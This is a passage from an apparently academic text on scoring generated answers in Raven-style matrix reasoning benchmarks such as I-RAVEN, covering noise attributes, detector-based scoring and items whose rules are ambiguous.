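Noise attributes make generated answers hard to learn as well as hard to score. A network trained to reproduce one answer is penalised for drawing another that is just as correct. In a multiple-choice problem, a network can learn from the candidates which differences matter, since only one candidate obeys the rules. RAISE doesn't have that guidance. When Shi and colleagues removed the noise in object attributes from problems with a 2×2 grid, RAISE's accuracy on I-RAVEN rose from 71.3% to 97.9%, even though it trained with fewer rule labels.

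A fairer score would check only the attributes that have a rule. The program that made the matrix can supply the values each rule permits, but a person or an object detector has to read the values from the drawing. The 22 people did this for Pekar and colleagues. A detector could do it at scale, with some errors. Xu and colleagues' detectors were 96.2% accurate on average. If that figure applies to each attribute and the errors are independent, the detectors would read type, size and colour all correctly in about 89% of single-object panels.

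A model needs no such reader if it writes the attributes as text, as GPT-4 did when Gendron and colleagues asked it to describe the missing panel. DESIGMA and the Open Matrices Item Bank don't need one either, because a computer can record exactly which symbols someone selected.

Checking answers against the program's rules would still reject some reasonable ones. Xu and colleagues found I-RAVEN problems in which their method gave two candidates the same top score. In one, the first two rows each show a circle, a hexagon and a pentagon, in that order. The intended rule is a progression through the shapes, but the rows also fit a rule that each row contains the same three shapes in any order. The two rules lead to different answers, and a solver who has to produce the panel could defend either one. To score such a problem fairly, a designer would have to accept both answers or remove the problem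 from the test.
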